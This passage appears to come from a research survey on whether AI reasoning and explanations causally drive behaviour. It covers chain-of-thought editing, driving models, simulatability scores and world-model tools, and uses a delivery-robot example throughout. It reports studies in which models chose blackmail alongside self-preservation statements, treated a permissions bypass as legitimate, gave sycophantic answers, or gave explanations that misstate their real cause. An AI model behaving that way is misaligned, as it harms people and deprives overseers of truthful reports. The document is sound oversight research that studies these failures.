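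Ye and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On mathematical word problems, the average effect was 97 for Llama, 96 for DeepSeek and 61 for Gemma. On logic puzzles, it was 21 for Llama, 84 for DeepSeek and −52 for Gemma. Gemma solved 99% of the logic puzzles, so it evidently didn't need the steps it wrote, whereas DeepSeek depended heavily on the same kind of steps.

Ye and colleagues also report a "reasoning horizon" 70% to 85% of the way through the text, after which further steps have little effect or a harmful one, but their own figures vary more widely. The effect peaked at step 5 of 8 for DeepSeek on word problems, but at the last of 16 steps for both Llama and DeepSeek on logic puzzles, leaving no later steps in which it could decline. Deleting the later steps also makes the result harder to interpret. As Ye and colleagues acknowledge, a late step may have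 little effect because the earlier ones already settle the answer. If the robot's forecast comes near the end of its reasoning and has little effect, the overseer should check whether an earlier sentence implied it.

A test from September 2026 looks at activations instead of text, and so bears on the second causal picture. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, had models answer each question twice, once directly and once after reasoning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into recognisable features, to find the features active at the point of answering in both runs. They then removed these shared features from the direct run and measured the fall in the answer's probability:

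Δp = P(answer) − P(answer without the shared features).

Across five models and four sets of questions, removing the shared features had a much larger effect than removing the same number of other features. But the amount of overlap between the two runs was a weak predictor of the size of the effect. Above-average overlap raised the chance of an above-average effect by only 8% over the baseline. The features that mattered did not always appear in the written reasoning.

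Suppose a feature for lateness is active when the robot chooses A, both with and without written reasoning, and removing the feature makes the robot choose B. A forecast of lateness would then be driving the choice, even if editing the text had no effect. Conversely, a large Δp doesn't show that writing about lateness affected the choice, because the direct run omits all the written reasoning, not just the part about lateness.

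*Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents* edits the written reasoning of agents that call outside tools such as search engines. It tests whether writing out particular steps makes the final answer more likely to be supported by a fixed body of evidence, compared with edited steps or none. The robot's overseer instead needs to know whether the robot's action changes. Reversing a forecast could send the robot down another corridor without changing how well the evidence supports its final report.

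### A driving model that ignored its own decision

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) tested driving models that write out their reasoning before they act. The models receive camera images and a text description of the car's current motion, recent positions and navigation goal. They write an analysis of the scene that ends in a decision, such as slowing for a light, and then output a path for the next few seconds.

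The researchers built about 50,000 training samples from recordings of human driving in 61 kinds of situation. They then trained versions of the same model with different parts missing and tested them on 14 types of situation. The open-loop score compares the planned path with the human driver's, while the closed-loop score comes from a simulator that lets the model drive. These are the scores for three-second plans:

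| Version | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, vehicle text and written reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| No written reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| No written reasoning and no images | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Written reasoning, but no recent positions | 82.82 | 87.93 |
| Written reasoning, but no vehicle text at all | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Removing the reasoning made almost no difference, and a model that couldn't see the road did just as well. Removing the vehicle text lowered the open-loop test score by 38 points. Song and colleagues conclude that the models take a shortcut by extending the car's current motion without using the scene or the reasoning.

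These comparisons alone don't establish that the original model used the reasoning it wrote. The vehicle text includes the destination, and any driver who doesn't know whether to turn left will do worse. The closed-loop loss was also much smaller, at 13 points, so part of the open-loop loss may reflect reasonable paths that differed from the human's. More importantly, a model trained without reasoning can learn another way to reach the same score, whether or not the original model used its reasoning.

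In a more direct experiment, the researchers replaced the decision stated in the trained model's reasoning with an incompatible one from a different situation, then let the model go on to generate a path. The open-loop score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. It should have fallen sharply if the paths had followed the substituted decisions. However, the rest of the reasoning was unchanged and may still have supported the original path.

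To see what the path did depend on, Song and colleagues made small changes to the vehicle text. In this perturbation probe, they added a false sideways velocity equal to a fraction δ of the car's speed *v*, and measured how far the end of the planned path moved. They divided this distance by the distance that the false velocity would carry the car over the planning time T:

ratio = distance moved / (δ · v · T).

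A ratio of 0 means the model ignored the false velocity, and a ratio of 1 means the path moved exactly as far as the velocity implied. For a model that had also been trained with reinforcement learning, a δ of 0.02 moved the end of the path by 0.55 metres on average, a ratio of 1.00. A δ of 0.10 moved it by 5.89 metres, a ratio of 2.17.

Song and colleagues argue that a model reasoning about the scene would have resisted these changes, because the images showed the car's true position and heading. But still images show little about velocity, and a planner that relies on its instruments should produce a ratio near 1, though a ratio above 2 is harder to justify.

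A second version of the probe gives better evidence about the reasoning. The researchers mirrored the car's recent sideways movement, so that a leftward drift became a rightward one. The planned manoeuvre reversed direction, but in every output they inspected from the model with reinforcement learning, the written reasoning still supported the original turn. The text and the path evidently depended on different inputs, as in the second causal picture.

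The separation between forecast and action may instead come from how the researchers produced the training text. GPT-4.1 wrote it after seeing the path that the human driver went on to take, with instructions to explain the path, keep a predictive tone and never refer to the known future. Every forecast was therefore written after the fact to justify a path that had not depended on it. A model trained on such text learns to write convincing forecasts, but nothing forces it to use them when choosing a path. If the separation does come from this one training set, it may not be typical of driving models.

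The model could still have learned to use the text, because the decision in each training sample agreed with the path. It probably had little need to, since speed and recent positions almost determine where a car will be in three seconds. Two other results count against the rival explanation. A version trained by rewarding accurate paths, without the GPT-4.1 text, scored 77.84 with the vehicle text and 27.84 without it. GPT-4o, tested without driving training, wrote correct reasoning but still followed the false velocity. But neither result came from editing the reasoning. A cleaner test would train one model on text written before the writer sees the path and another on text written afterwards, then make the same edits to both models' reasoning.

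### Vehicles and robots that follow their text

In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (September 2026), Lin, Zhou and colleagues at the car maker Li Auto found that a driving model's choices followed its written reasoning. When they replaced the reasoning with a mismatched text, the model's score for choosing the right navigation command fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. When they kept the model's own reasoning and changed only the words for directions, the score was 16.80%. A version trained without reasoning scored 73.49%, so the task didn't require written reasoning, even though the text controlled the first model's choices.

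The same mismatched text had little effect on path planning, raising the average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. This fits the result of Song and colleagues, and suggests that written reasoning affects a choice between distinct commands more than a short continuation of the car's motion. The robot's choice between two corridors is closer to a command. But direction words almost state the command, so the large drop may show only that the model copies the conclusion written in the text, whereas with a forecast of lateness the model must still work out what to do.

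Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, came closer to testing such an inference with a driving model called Alpamayo 1.5. In one scene, the model approached a yellow left-turn arrow but wrote that it should accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green. When the researchers substituted text that identified the arrow and called for a stop, the model planned to slow down, and the error in its planned path fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres. They also built a system that steers the model's reasoning as it writes, which raised the share of correct reasoning from 75.9% to 90.0% and reduced collisions in difficult scenes by 30.4%.

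The same method made DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a robot arm, more accurate about whether the arm was holding an object (from 69.3% to 90.2% correct), but the model completed about as many tasks as before. Yet *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports that putting the wrong object name in a robot's reasoning lowered its success rate by 20.8 percentage points. When the robot's instruction was wrong, inserting correct reasoning recovered 47.8 points of the lost success. According to Karnik and colleagues, that robot also ran on DeepThinkVLA. One model can therefore respond strongly to some sentences in its reasoning and hardly at all to others, so an overseer has to test the sentence that contains the forecast.

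### Unnatural edits, repairs and repeated forecasts

One objection to all these experiments is that a model may ignore a handwritten sentence because it doesn't fit the surrounding reasoning, even if it would have acted on the same idea in its own words. Macar and colleagues tested this in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or reveal private information. They inserted sentences expressing ideas such as doubt or concern about consequences, some handwritten and others taken from different pieces of reasoning. They also tried resampling, in which the model continues many times from the same point and the researchers keep the continuations that happen to express the idea.

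The handwritten and borrowed sentences had almost no effect. The resampled ones had much larger effects, and some eliminated the behaviour. This weakens negative results from other kinds of edit, including Khanzadeh's and those from substituting decisions in the driving study. For the robot, an overseer could restart the reasoning just before the forecast, collect runs in which the robot writes that B will be on time, and see which route it takes. But a robot with a firm forecast may almost never write that.

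The model may also undo the edit. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found that reasoning models usually recovered from seven kinds of change to their written reasoning. Larger models recovered better, and expressions of doubt were central to recovery. After reading "Route B will be on time", the robot might write, "Wait, there is a cart in the corridor", restore its original forecast and take A. An overseer who looked only at the route would conclude that the forecast had no effect, even though the robot may have acted on the forecast it restored.

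When a model reintroduces a removed idea, Macar and colleagues resample until the idea stays out of the text. In the blackmail scenario, they did this with statements of self-preservation, such as a model's claim that its survival came first. These statements usually disappeared after one to four attempts. Removing them had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail, even though a reader would naturally have taken self-preservation for the motive. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect. The model could still have been motivated by self-preservation without stating it.

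Editing the stated forecast may leave other sentences that carry the same forecast. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested agents that had to move unlocked files to an archive without touching locked ones. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and had Qwen3-8B reason about each. With the reasoning it wrote for the locked version, the model never moved the file. When they gave it the reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs. But editing only the statements about the lock changed its decision to move the file in just one pair.

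The rest of the text presumably still contained the old conclusion about what to do. In the robot's case, deleting everything after the forecast removes a later sentence such as "So I'll take A", but an earlier remark about a cart may still imply that B will be slow, so the overseer should change any such remarks too. It would be easier to swap in the entire reasoning from a morning when B was clear, but that would also bring in that morning's recommendation. If the robot then changed its route, the overseer would know that the text matters but not whether the forecast does.

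Finally, the robot may have several reasons for the same action, such as expecting both a delay and a collision on route B. If it has written down both forecasts, the overseer should reverse each one separately and then both together. Suppose the robot takes route A in 88% of runs when only the delay forecast is reversed, 89% when only the collision forecast is reversed, and 30% when both are. Either forecast alone was then nearly enough to keep it on A.

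### When the task needs the writing

Editing the reasoning is most informative when the model can't do the task without writing. The file task is an example, because background events changed the locks and the agent had to work out their new state from the history. Qwen3-8B broke the rule about locks in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file when it acted directly, but in between 1.4% and 2.3% when it reasoned before each action. Filler of the same length gave no such benefit in tests on saved histories, so the content of the reasoning mattered.

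In those tests, giving the model an accurate table of the locks reduced the share of bad attempts from 49% to 32%, while the model's own reasoning reduced it to 6%. Mouseli and Moayedi suggest that the reasoning also connects the facts to the permitted actions. Models differed in how much their actions depended on the written reasoning. When the lock had changed since the model last read its state, swapping the reasoning changed what Qwen3-8B did but had little effect on the newer Qwen3.5-9B.

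A model that can solve a task directly may ignore its written steps. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) used tasks in which the steps determine one correct result, such as adding up a grading checklist or following a short program. The researchers edited the steps and checked whether each of 12 models gave the new result. On three of the four sets of tasks, the share of cases in which the answer matched the steps fell by roughly 20 percentage points when a match was required after the edit as well as before it. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, gave answers that matched its original program steps 74% of the time, but matched both the original and the edited steps only 16% of the time. It could apparently work out the result from the program itself.

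When Somov and colleagues had models pass the steps to a tool that did the final calculation, most of the gap disappeared. An engineer could likewise have the delivery robot write down each route's chance of being on time and its battery use, and let a simple program choose the route. Changing the forecast for B from 0.3 to 0.9 would then change B's score by a known amount. The overseer would still have to check that the robot had written its actual forecast rather than numbers picked to produce a route it already preferred.

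Designers may have a reason to make a model act before it explains itself. When Lin, Zhou and colleagues trained a version of their driving model to choose first and explain afterwards, its score for navigation commands rose from 72.14% to 74.50%. Success at controlling a robot arm rose from 67.1% to 69.2% after the same change. An explanation written after an action can't have influenced it, so an overseer would learn nothing about that action by editing the explanation.

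## Judging an explanation by whether it predicts behaviour in new situations

If an agent wrote its explanation after acting, an overseer can't test the explanation by editing it, but can still use it to predict what the agent will do next. If the delivery robot avoided route B because it expected to be late, clearing the corridor should make it take B, and repainting the floor should make no difference. Simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer make such predictions.

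The observer first sees the original situation and the robot's choice, and predicts what the robot would do in a changed situation. The observer then reads the explanation and predicts again. Finally, the overseer puts the robot in the changed situation to check both predictions. If the observer is right in 60 of 100 changed situations without the explanation and in 80 with it, the explanation has improved accuracy by 20 percentage points. The first prediction is needed because an observer may guess correctly without the explanation, for instance by assuming that robots avoid blocked corridors.

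### A score for predictive explanations

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The robot's explanation scores (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. A score of 1 means that the observer made every prediction correctly with the explanation, 0 means that the explanation didn't help, and a negative score means that it made the observer's predictions less accurate.

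The score depends heavily on which changed situations are used. Altering one feature at a time misses the way features combine, and artificial edits can produce nonsense, such as patients with medically inconsistent records. Large changes test what the observer knows about the model beyond its explanation. For example, a model may answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explain this by comparing their weights. To predict its answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer also has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

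Mayne and colleagues therefore mostly used pairs of real records that differed in at most two features. They took 7,000 pairs from seven datasets covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas for a self-driving car. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used five language models as observers, four of which were also among the 18 tested.

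Explanations helped observers predict the behaviour of all 18 models, with scores from 0.11 to 0.37. For GPT-5.2, the observers' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, which gives a score of 0.35. Scores varied widely by subject. The mean was 0.43 for diabetes but only 0.06 for the moral dilemmas, where explanations from Gemma 3 12B made predictions worse (−0.30).

In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation. Some observers might have been wrong without it too, but in one case the explanation was plainly misleading. GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on into four men and swerving into four women. It drove on and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

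### How much the explanation contributes

Mayne and colleagues tested whether it mattered which model wrote the explanation. They replaced each explanation with one written by a different family's model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were only slightly better. For the GPT-5 family, the score was 0.36 with its own explanations and 0.32 with the replacements. Across the five families, the replacements provided 88% to 95% of the benefit of the models' own explanations.

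Mayne and colleagues take the remaining difference as evidence that models have information about themselves that outside observers can't see. The larger part of the benefit, which another model's explanations also provide, is harder to interpret. Two models may decide for the same reasons, in which case one model's explanation is also true of the other. But an explanation may also help just by making the original answer seem unlikely to change. In cases where the answer stayed the same, one observer, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a change 35% of the time without explanations and 18% of the time with them.

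Language models can also make poor observers because they already know how to do the task. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict how another model would classify texts. On several datasets, the observers were right more than 70% of the time when they knew only the names of the categories, and explanations changed few of their predictions. When the researchers hid the category names, the best explanation was one that just revealed them. Likewise, an observer who can see a cart in corridor B will predict route A whatever explanation the robot gives. Poché and colleagues recommend including more cases in which the classifying model makes mistakes, because knowing the task helps less there.

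People and language models may use explanations differently. Hong and Roth (2026) tested both as observers in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, using simulatability as a measure of how useful an explanation is.

### Training models to give predictive reasons

If an observer can score an explanation, developers can train a model to raise the score. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) did this with questions that contained a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. An observer read the model's reasoning and predicted how the model would answer the same question with the cue removed. When the observer was wrong, the model rewrote its reasoning to be explicit about the cue's influence. Training then made the successful rewrites more likely and the original reasoning less likely.

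Hase and Potts scored the observer by

√(share of influenced answers detected × (1 − false alarm rate)),

so that a model couldn't do well by blaming the cue every time. Training raised this score by 31 to 48 points out of 100 on four sets of questions. On one set, which tested logical entailment, the share of influenced answers that the observer detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. In another example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's doughnut and added that she thought it wasn't. The trained model reasoned that it was wrong, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." It still gave in to the user, because the training rewards admitting an influence and not resisting it.

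The method worked much less well on other changes. With varied questions written by a language model, accuracy improved by only about 2 points, and on two of the four sets this was because the model's answers became easier to predict, not because its reasoning became more informative. The score rose only from 53 to 57 for cues against an answer, such as a note marking it as incorrect, but from 34 to 72 for cues in favour of an answer. Hase and Potts trained separate models for cues and for varied questions, and saw no transfer from one to the other.

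This training also has a drawback for an overseer checking forecasts, because it rewards rewritten reasoning for helping an observer predict the model's behaviour, whether or not the model used that reasoning to choose. A robot could learn to write "B would have made me late" on exactly the mornings when it was going to avoid B anyway.

### Finding behaviour that nobody planted

CHIVE, the prompt-editing system that Karvonen and colleagues built at Anthropic, looks for causes that researchers did not plant. It works in four steps:

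1. It collects 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations.
2. A language model reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. An investigating agent proposes causes and tests them with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, collecting new responses each time.
4. A separate judge checks how well the experiments support the explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining a function called randomNum(max, min), and in 26 of 30 responses it wrongly described "max" as the upper limit of the output. When the agent renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses. Removing the surrounding code did not reduce the mistake, so the input names had evidently caused it.

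Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effects of the edits in CHIVE. They don't treat its written explanations as correct, because many probably leave out causes or get some wrong. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour substantially. When one edit had this effect and another didn't, Claude rated the first as more likely about 81% of the time. It did no better with access to descriptions of the model's activations, including those from activation oracles and natural language autoencoders. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but explicitly connected them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that substantially changed the behaviour. If a description of the robot's activations mentions both lateness and route A, the overseer still doesn't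 know whether one led to the other.

In their summary, Karvonen and colleagues apply this lesson to Anthropic's safety reports. A statement that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy" is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have left the permissions alone. They recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive until someone tests them by intervening.

They also trained models to predict how edits to the input would change their own answers. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that removing a user's opinion would change its answer. Afterwards, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where one occurred and 9% of those where none did, although its training had not included planted opinions. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B still predicted too few changes, identifying only 11% of the cases where one occurred. Self-knowledge doesn't seem to explain the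 improvement, because Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B, predicted that model's behaviour as well as the model itself did.

Training the models to write full explanations was less successful. The explanations helped weak observers, but they were confident, specific and often wrong, which misled strong observers. Before training, the models' explanations had not helped, unlike those in the study by Mayne and colleagues. Karvonen and colleagues suggest the results may differ because Mayne and colleagues studied classifications of structured records, while CHIVE looks for oddities in open-ended conversations. Other researchers have since used CHIVE as a source of training data, including for Qwen3.6-27B in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026).

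### Testing explanations of game-playing agents

A language model can also explain the choices of a separate agent. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) did this for three agents they trained with deep Q-learning to play the survival game Crafter. One seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. Their method, FAX, checks a draft explanation before a user sees it.

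The language model begins by gathering evidence with four tools. One uses Shapley values to estimate which features of the game influenced the action, and another summarises important moments in the current game. Kim and colleagues treat both as sources of ideas that may be wrong. The other two tools run the agent. A state editor changes the game and reports what the agent then does, and a search tool looks for small changes to the game that alter the agent's action.

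After writing a draft, the language model splits it into separate claims. Suppose one claim is that the agent made a stone pickaxe because it wanted to gather iron. The language model can remove the iron from the game state and see whether the agent still makes the pickaxe. If it does, the claim is refuted. If the agent's action changes as predicted, the claim has some support. If the edit is invalid or the result is unclear, the claim remains unverified. The language model can run up to three tests per claim. It then writes a final answer that keeps the supported claims, corrects or removes the refuted ones, and omits the unverified ones or states them cautiously.

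To score an answer, an evaluator (the same language model with different instructions) turns it into five predictions, each consisting of an edit to the game and the action that should follow. The researchers then run the agent on the edited game, and the score is the share of correct predictions. The benchmark contains 41 combinations of agent, situation and question:

| Type of question | Example | Draft without checks | FAX |
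|---|---|---|---|
| Why | Why does the model collect wood? | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| What if | Does it change its action if its inventory is empty? | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| When | When will the model sleep? | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Plan | What is the model's future plan? | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Average | | 0.17 | 0.46 |

The best of the other methods, which displayed the output of several tools, averaged 0.20. Asking the language model to reflect on its draft and rewrite it, without running any tests, gave 0.18. The unchecked drafts were as fluent and relevant as the FAX answers, so a reader could not have told from the writing which to trust.

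Part of FAX's advantage may come from the scoring. FAX checks its claims with the same state editor that later tests its answers, so it can report the result of an edit and then get credit when the evaluator tries a similar one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not give a rival method the same number of extra queries to the agent. The predictions also come from the answer, so the tests may be easier for an answer that makes a few simple claims.

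The researchers also tested FAX on three standard datasets about diabetes, reoffending and credit. A language model with no access to the classifier scored 0.74, slightly above FAX's 0.70, because it could guess the classifier's behaviour from general knowledge. The researchers then retrained each classifier without its most important feature. The language model's score fell (the paper gives both 0.60 and 0.68), while FAX scored 0.71.

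### Questions about the agent's plans

The ten questions about plans come closest to testing a stated forecast. Six are about the agent's immediate plan and four are about its future plan. An answer might be that the agent will collect wood and then make a pickaxe.

The scoring checks such an answer only against the agent's next action after an edit. For example, the evaluator could add wood to the inventory and predict that the agent will make a pickaxe. If the agent does, the explanation correctly described what it does when it has wood, but this doesn't show that the agent expected to make a pickaxe when it set off to collect the wood. The agents learned only values, so they may have no such expectation, and the "plan" may exist only in the language model's description of them.

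Two additions would make the questions more informative. Letting the agent continue from the original situation would test the accuracy of its forecast by showing whether it collects wood and makes a pickaxe. Giving it a pickaxe at the start would test whether the pickaxe was its reason for collecting wood, as in the guaranteed-outcome test. If it still collects wood, it may want the wood for something else or collect it out of habit.

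### Right predictions from the wrong cause

An explanation can predict behaviour perfectly while naming the wrong cause, if the named cause and the real one occur together in every test. Suppose the warehouse staff put down a red marking whenever a cart blocks corridor B, and remove it when they move the cart. The robot says it avoids B because going that way would make it late. An observer who believes this will predict the robot's route correctly every morning, even if the robot is avoiding the marking.

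| Corridor B | Marking | A robot that avoids lateness takes | A robot that avoids red takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Red | A | A |
| Clear | None | B | B |
| Clear | Red | B | A |
| Blocked | None | A | B |

The overseer can tell the robots apart using either of the last two rows, but not the first two, however many mornings the tests run. Moving the cart and leaving the marking in place is easier to arrange, since the other test may send a robot into a blocked corridor.

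CHIVE found a similar case in Qwen3-8B. The model had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, and it chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses. In its reasoning, the model said it chose the show because it was popular, which would have predicted this result. But the show was also first on the list. When the investigating agent moved it to the end, the model chose it in only four of 30 responses.

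The robot that misreports its forecast is harder to catch. It really takes A to save battery but, as in the earlier example, it switches to B if the overseer makes B certain to be on time. Repainting the floor does not change its choice, and both results fit its false explanation. The overseer could expose it by plugging it in, so that battery use no longer matters. The robot would then take B, which it expects to be more punctual, while an observer who believed its stated figures would predict A.

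Realistic test cases make this problem worse. Mayne and colleagues draw their pairs from real records to avoid implausible combinations, but features that nearly always change together in the records will rarely change separately in the tests. An overseer may need to test a case, such as a red marking in front of an empty corridor, because it seldom occurs.

### Why prediction may be enough

Mayne and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that an explanation can describe how a model decides even if the written text did not cause the decision. They expect this to matter more as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. They also point out that tests with planted cues are becoming less useful because the newest models often ignore the cues, whereas a model should always change its answer when something relevant changes.

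The practical case for this view is that a warehouse manager mostly wants to know which corridor the robot will take tomorrow. If the marking and the cart always appear together, confusing them does no harm. But an explanation that confuses them fails without warning on the first day they appear separately, perhaps because someone has repainted the floor, even if it predicted every earlier trip.

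Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their score is an average, which may not be enough where a single failure is dangerous. They also say they don't know whether it would be reliable for a model with a reason to mislead. Karvonen and colleagues add that anyone who can run the changed situation doesn't need a prediction about it. Overseers most need explanations for situations they can't try out, such as a fire in the warehouse, but in those situations they also can't run the extra case that would reveal a wrong cause.

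## Agents that record a simulated outcome before acting

An overseer has less to infer if the forecast is on record. An engineer could give the delivery robot a separate simulator and have it simulate route B before choosing a route. The simulator returns "arrival at 12:20", and a log stores the query, the forecast and the route the robot then takes. If the robot later reports that B would have made it late, the overseer can check the log to see whether it received that forecast.

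The log doesn't show whether the robot relied on the answer. It may have chosen A before asking, or it may have read the answer and not believed it, in which case its own forecast differed from the one it received.

### Simulators as optional tools

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested how nine vision-language models use a simulator. The models had to cross a frozen lake on a grid, find their way through realistic rooms, move objects with a robot arm and solve Sokoban puzzles. In these control tasks, the simulator was a copy of the environment, so its forecasts were accurate. Each model did the tasks without the simulator, with the option to use it, and with instructions to use it before every action.

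| Model | Success without simulator | Optional | Compulsory | Episodes with a simulation when optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 4% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 30% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 16% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 38% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | 23% | 99.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42% | 38% | 27% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 8% | 7% |
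| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 24% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 24% | 22% |

Access to accurate forecasts made six of the nine models worse. The loss was up to 5% according to the paper's abstract, but Llama 4 Maverick's average fell by 8 percentage points. Only the two GPT-5 models improved, by 1 and 2 points, and these gains could be chance because each model attempted each task once. GPT-5's clearest gain was on the frozen lake task, where its success rate rose from 77% to 89%.

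The models also answered questions about spatial relations in images, and could use a video generator as the simulator. Five of the nine used it on fewer than 1% of questions, GPT-5 never used it, and average accuracy hardly changed.

Qian and colleagues report that agents misused the predicted futures about 15% of the time. To find out how, they examined 60 cases by hand and then had GPT-4o compare transcripts from runs with and without the simulator. GPT-4o's main diagnosis matched theirs in 82% of the 60 cases. They sort the errors into three groups. Some agents simulated needlessly, failed to simulate when it would have helped, or made vague requests. Others misread the result. Still others had no stable way of acting on it, which was the main problem in the control tasks, where agents repeated actions or kept replanning without making progress. These diagnoses are judgements about transcripts,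 and the researchers did not test whether changing a forecast changed the agent's action.

The experiment's rules may partly explain the losses of 9 to 25 points when simulation was required. In Qian and colleagues' algorithm, a simulation uses one of an episode's 15 turns, just as a real action does. When required to simulate, GPT-4o-mini averaged 12.3 simulations in episodes averaging 14.4 turns, which would leave it about two turns for real actions.

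Later results with stronger models are better. *DynaDrive-Bench* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had eight language models manage a person's driving day in a simulated city, including when to leave, where to park and when to refuel. Its SimAct method requires an agent to simulate its plans at the start and after any disruption. The method then recommends the cheapest plan that works, but the agent can choose a different one. All eight agents scored higher with SimAct, and their average rose from 34.6 to 48.2 out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 38.3 to 62.5.

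Some of this gain came from showing the agents what the benchmark scored, because the tool ranked plans by the benchmark's cost formula. A version without the formula's weights kept over half of the average gain. Simulating also took no time in the simulated city, so it didn't use up the agents' day. Requiring agents to simulate evidently doesn't have to do harm, but they can still fail to use the forecasts they record. When Hu and colleagues had the tool return forecasts without a recommendation, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ignored lower-cost plans that it had itself simulated.

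### The swap test

An overseer can test whether an agent uses the simulator's answer by replacing it with a different, credible one and checking whether the agent's choice changes accordingly. As in the test on written reasoning, the overseer restarts the robot many times from the same point, just before it reads the answer about route B. In some runs the robot reads a rewording of "arrival at 12:20", and in the others it reads "arrival at 11:55".

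The changed answer has to fit everything else the robot can observe. If its camera shows a cart in corridor B, the robot may reject a prediction of punctual arrival as a mistake, even though it normally relies on the simulator. If the robot can query the simulator again, later answers have to agree with the changed one. This test has one advantage over editing the robot's written reasoning, because the robot already treats the simulator's answer as outside input, so a substituted sentence doesn't clash with its own style or train of thought.

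Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, ran swaps of this kind on 1,590 decisions in a text game about household chores. Their agent chose among four actions. It read a note beside each one, rated the action from 1 to 9 and took the highest-rated. The researchers changed only the notes and measured how often the agent chose the best action:

| Note beside each action | Llama 8B | Qwen 27B | Gemma 31B |
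|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Neutral text of the same length | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| The model's own simulation | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| The true outcome | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| The true outcome with success and failure reversed | 57.9% | 77.8% | 75.5% |
| The true outcome of a different action | 56.2% | 74.5% | 74.2% |

False outcomes misled all three models, so they did use the notes. But their own simulations barely changed their accuracy. Chen and Chen explain that a model's own forecast mostly repeats what the model already considers when it rates the action. The two larger models' simulations flagged an impossible action about 80% of the time when the model already rated that action lowest, and about 62% of the time otherwise.

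An overseer who only deleted the forecast could therefore wrongly conclude that the agent ignores forecasts. The swap shows that a different forecast would have changed some choices, but not that the agent needed the written forecast to make the choice it made, because the same expectation may have affected the rating in another way.

A simulation can still change a single decision. In one case, Llama was standing at a bin that held the CD it needed. It rated taking the CD at 7.34 and going to the bin, a useless move because it was already there, at 6.82. Its simulation of going to the bin described arriving and finding the CD, which raised that move's rating to 7.47, so the agent chose it over taking the CD. With the true outcome ("Nothing happens") instead, the rating fell to 5.04.

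Agents differ in how readily they follow a tool. *ToolGate* (2026) examined 309 cases in which an image-reading agent had the right answer and then received a wrong tool output. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them, or 14%.

Some designs record the agent's choice before and after it sees a forecast. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agent drafts an action, receives a forecast of its result if the world model is confident enough, and then chooses again. A change between the draft and the final action suggests that the forecast influenced the choice. But the agent chooses partly at random, so the overseer also needs to know how often it changes its choice without a forecast.

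### Choosing by a fixed rule

Instead of testing whether the robot follows its forecasts, an engineer can take the final choice away from it. WebDreamer, which Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, works this way on websites, where a wrong click may place an order that nobody can undo. A language model proposes several actions and discards those that look irrelevant. A world model, which is also a language model, describes how the page would change after each remaining action. A scorer rates each description as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and averages several ratings. The program then executes

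a\* = the action *a* with the highest score(sim(o, a)),

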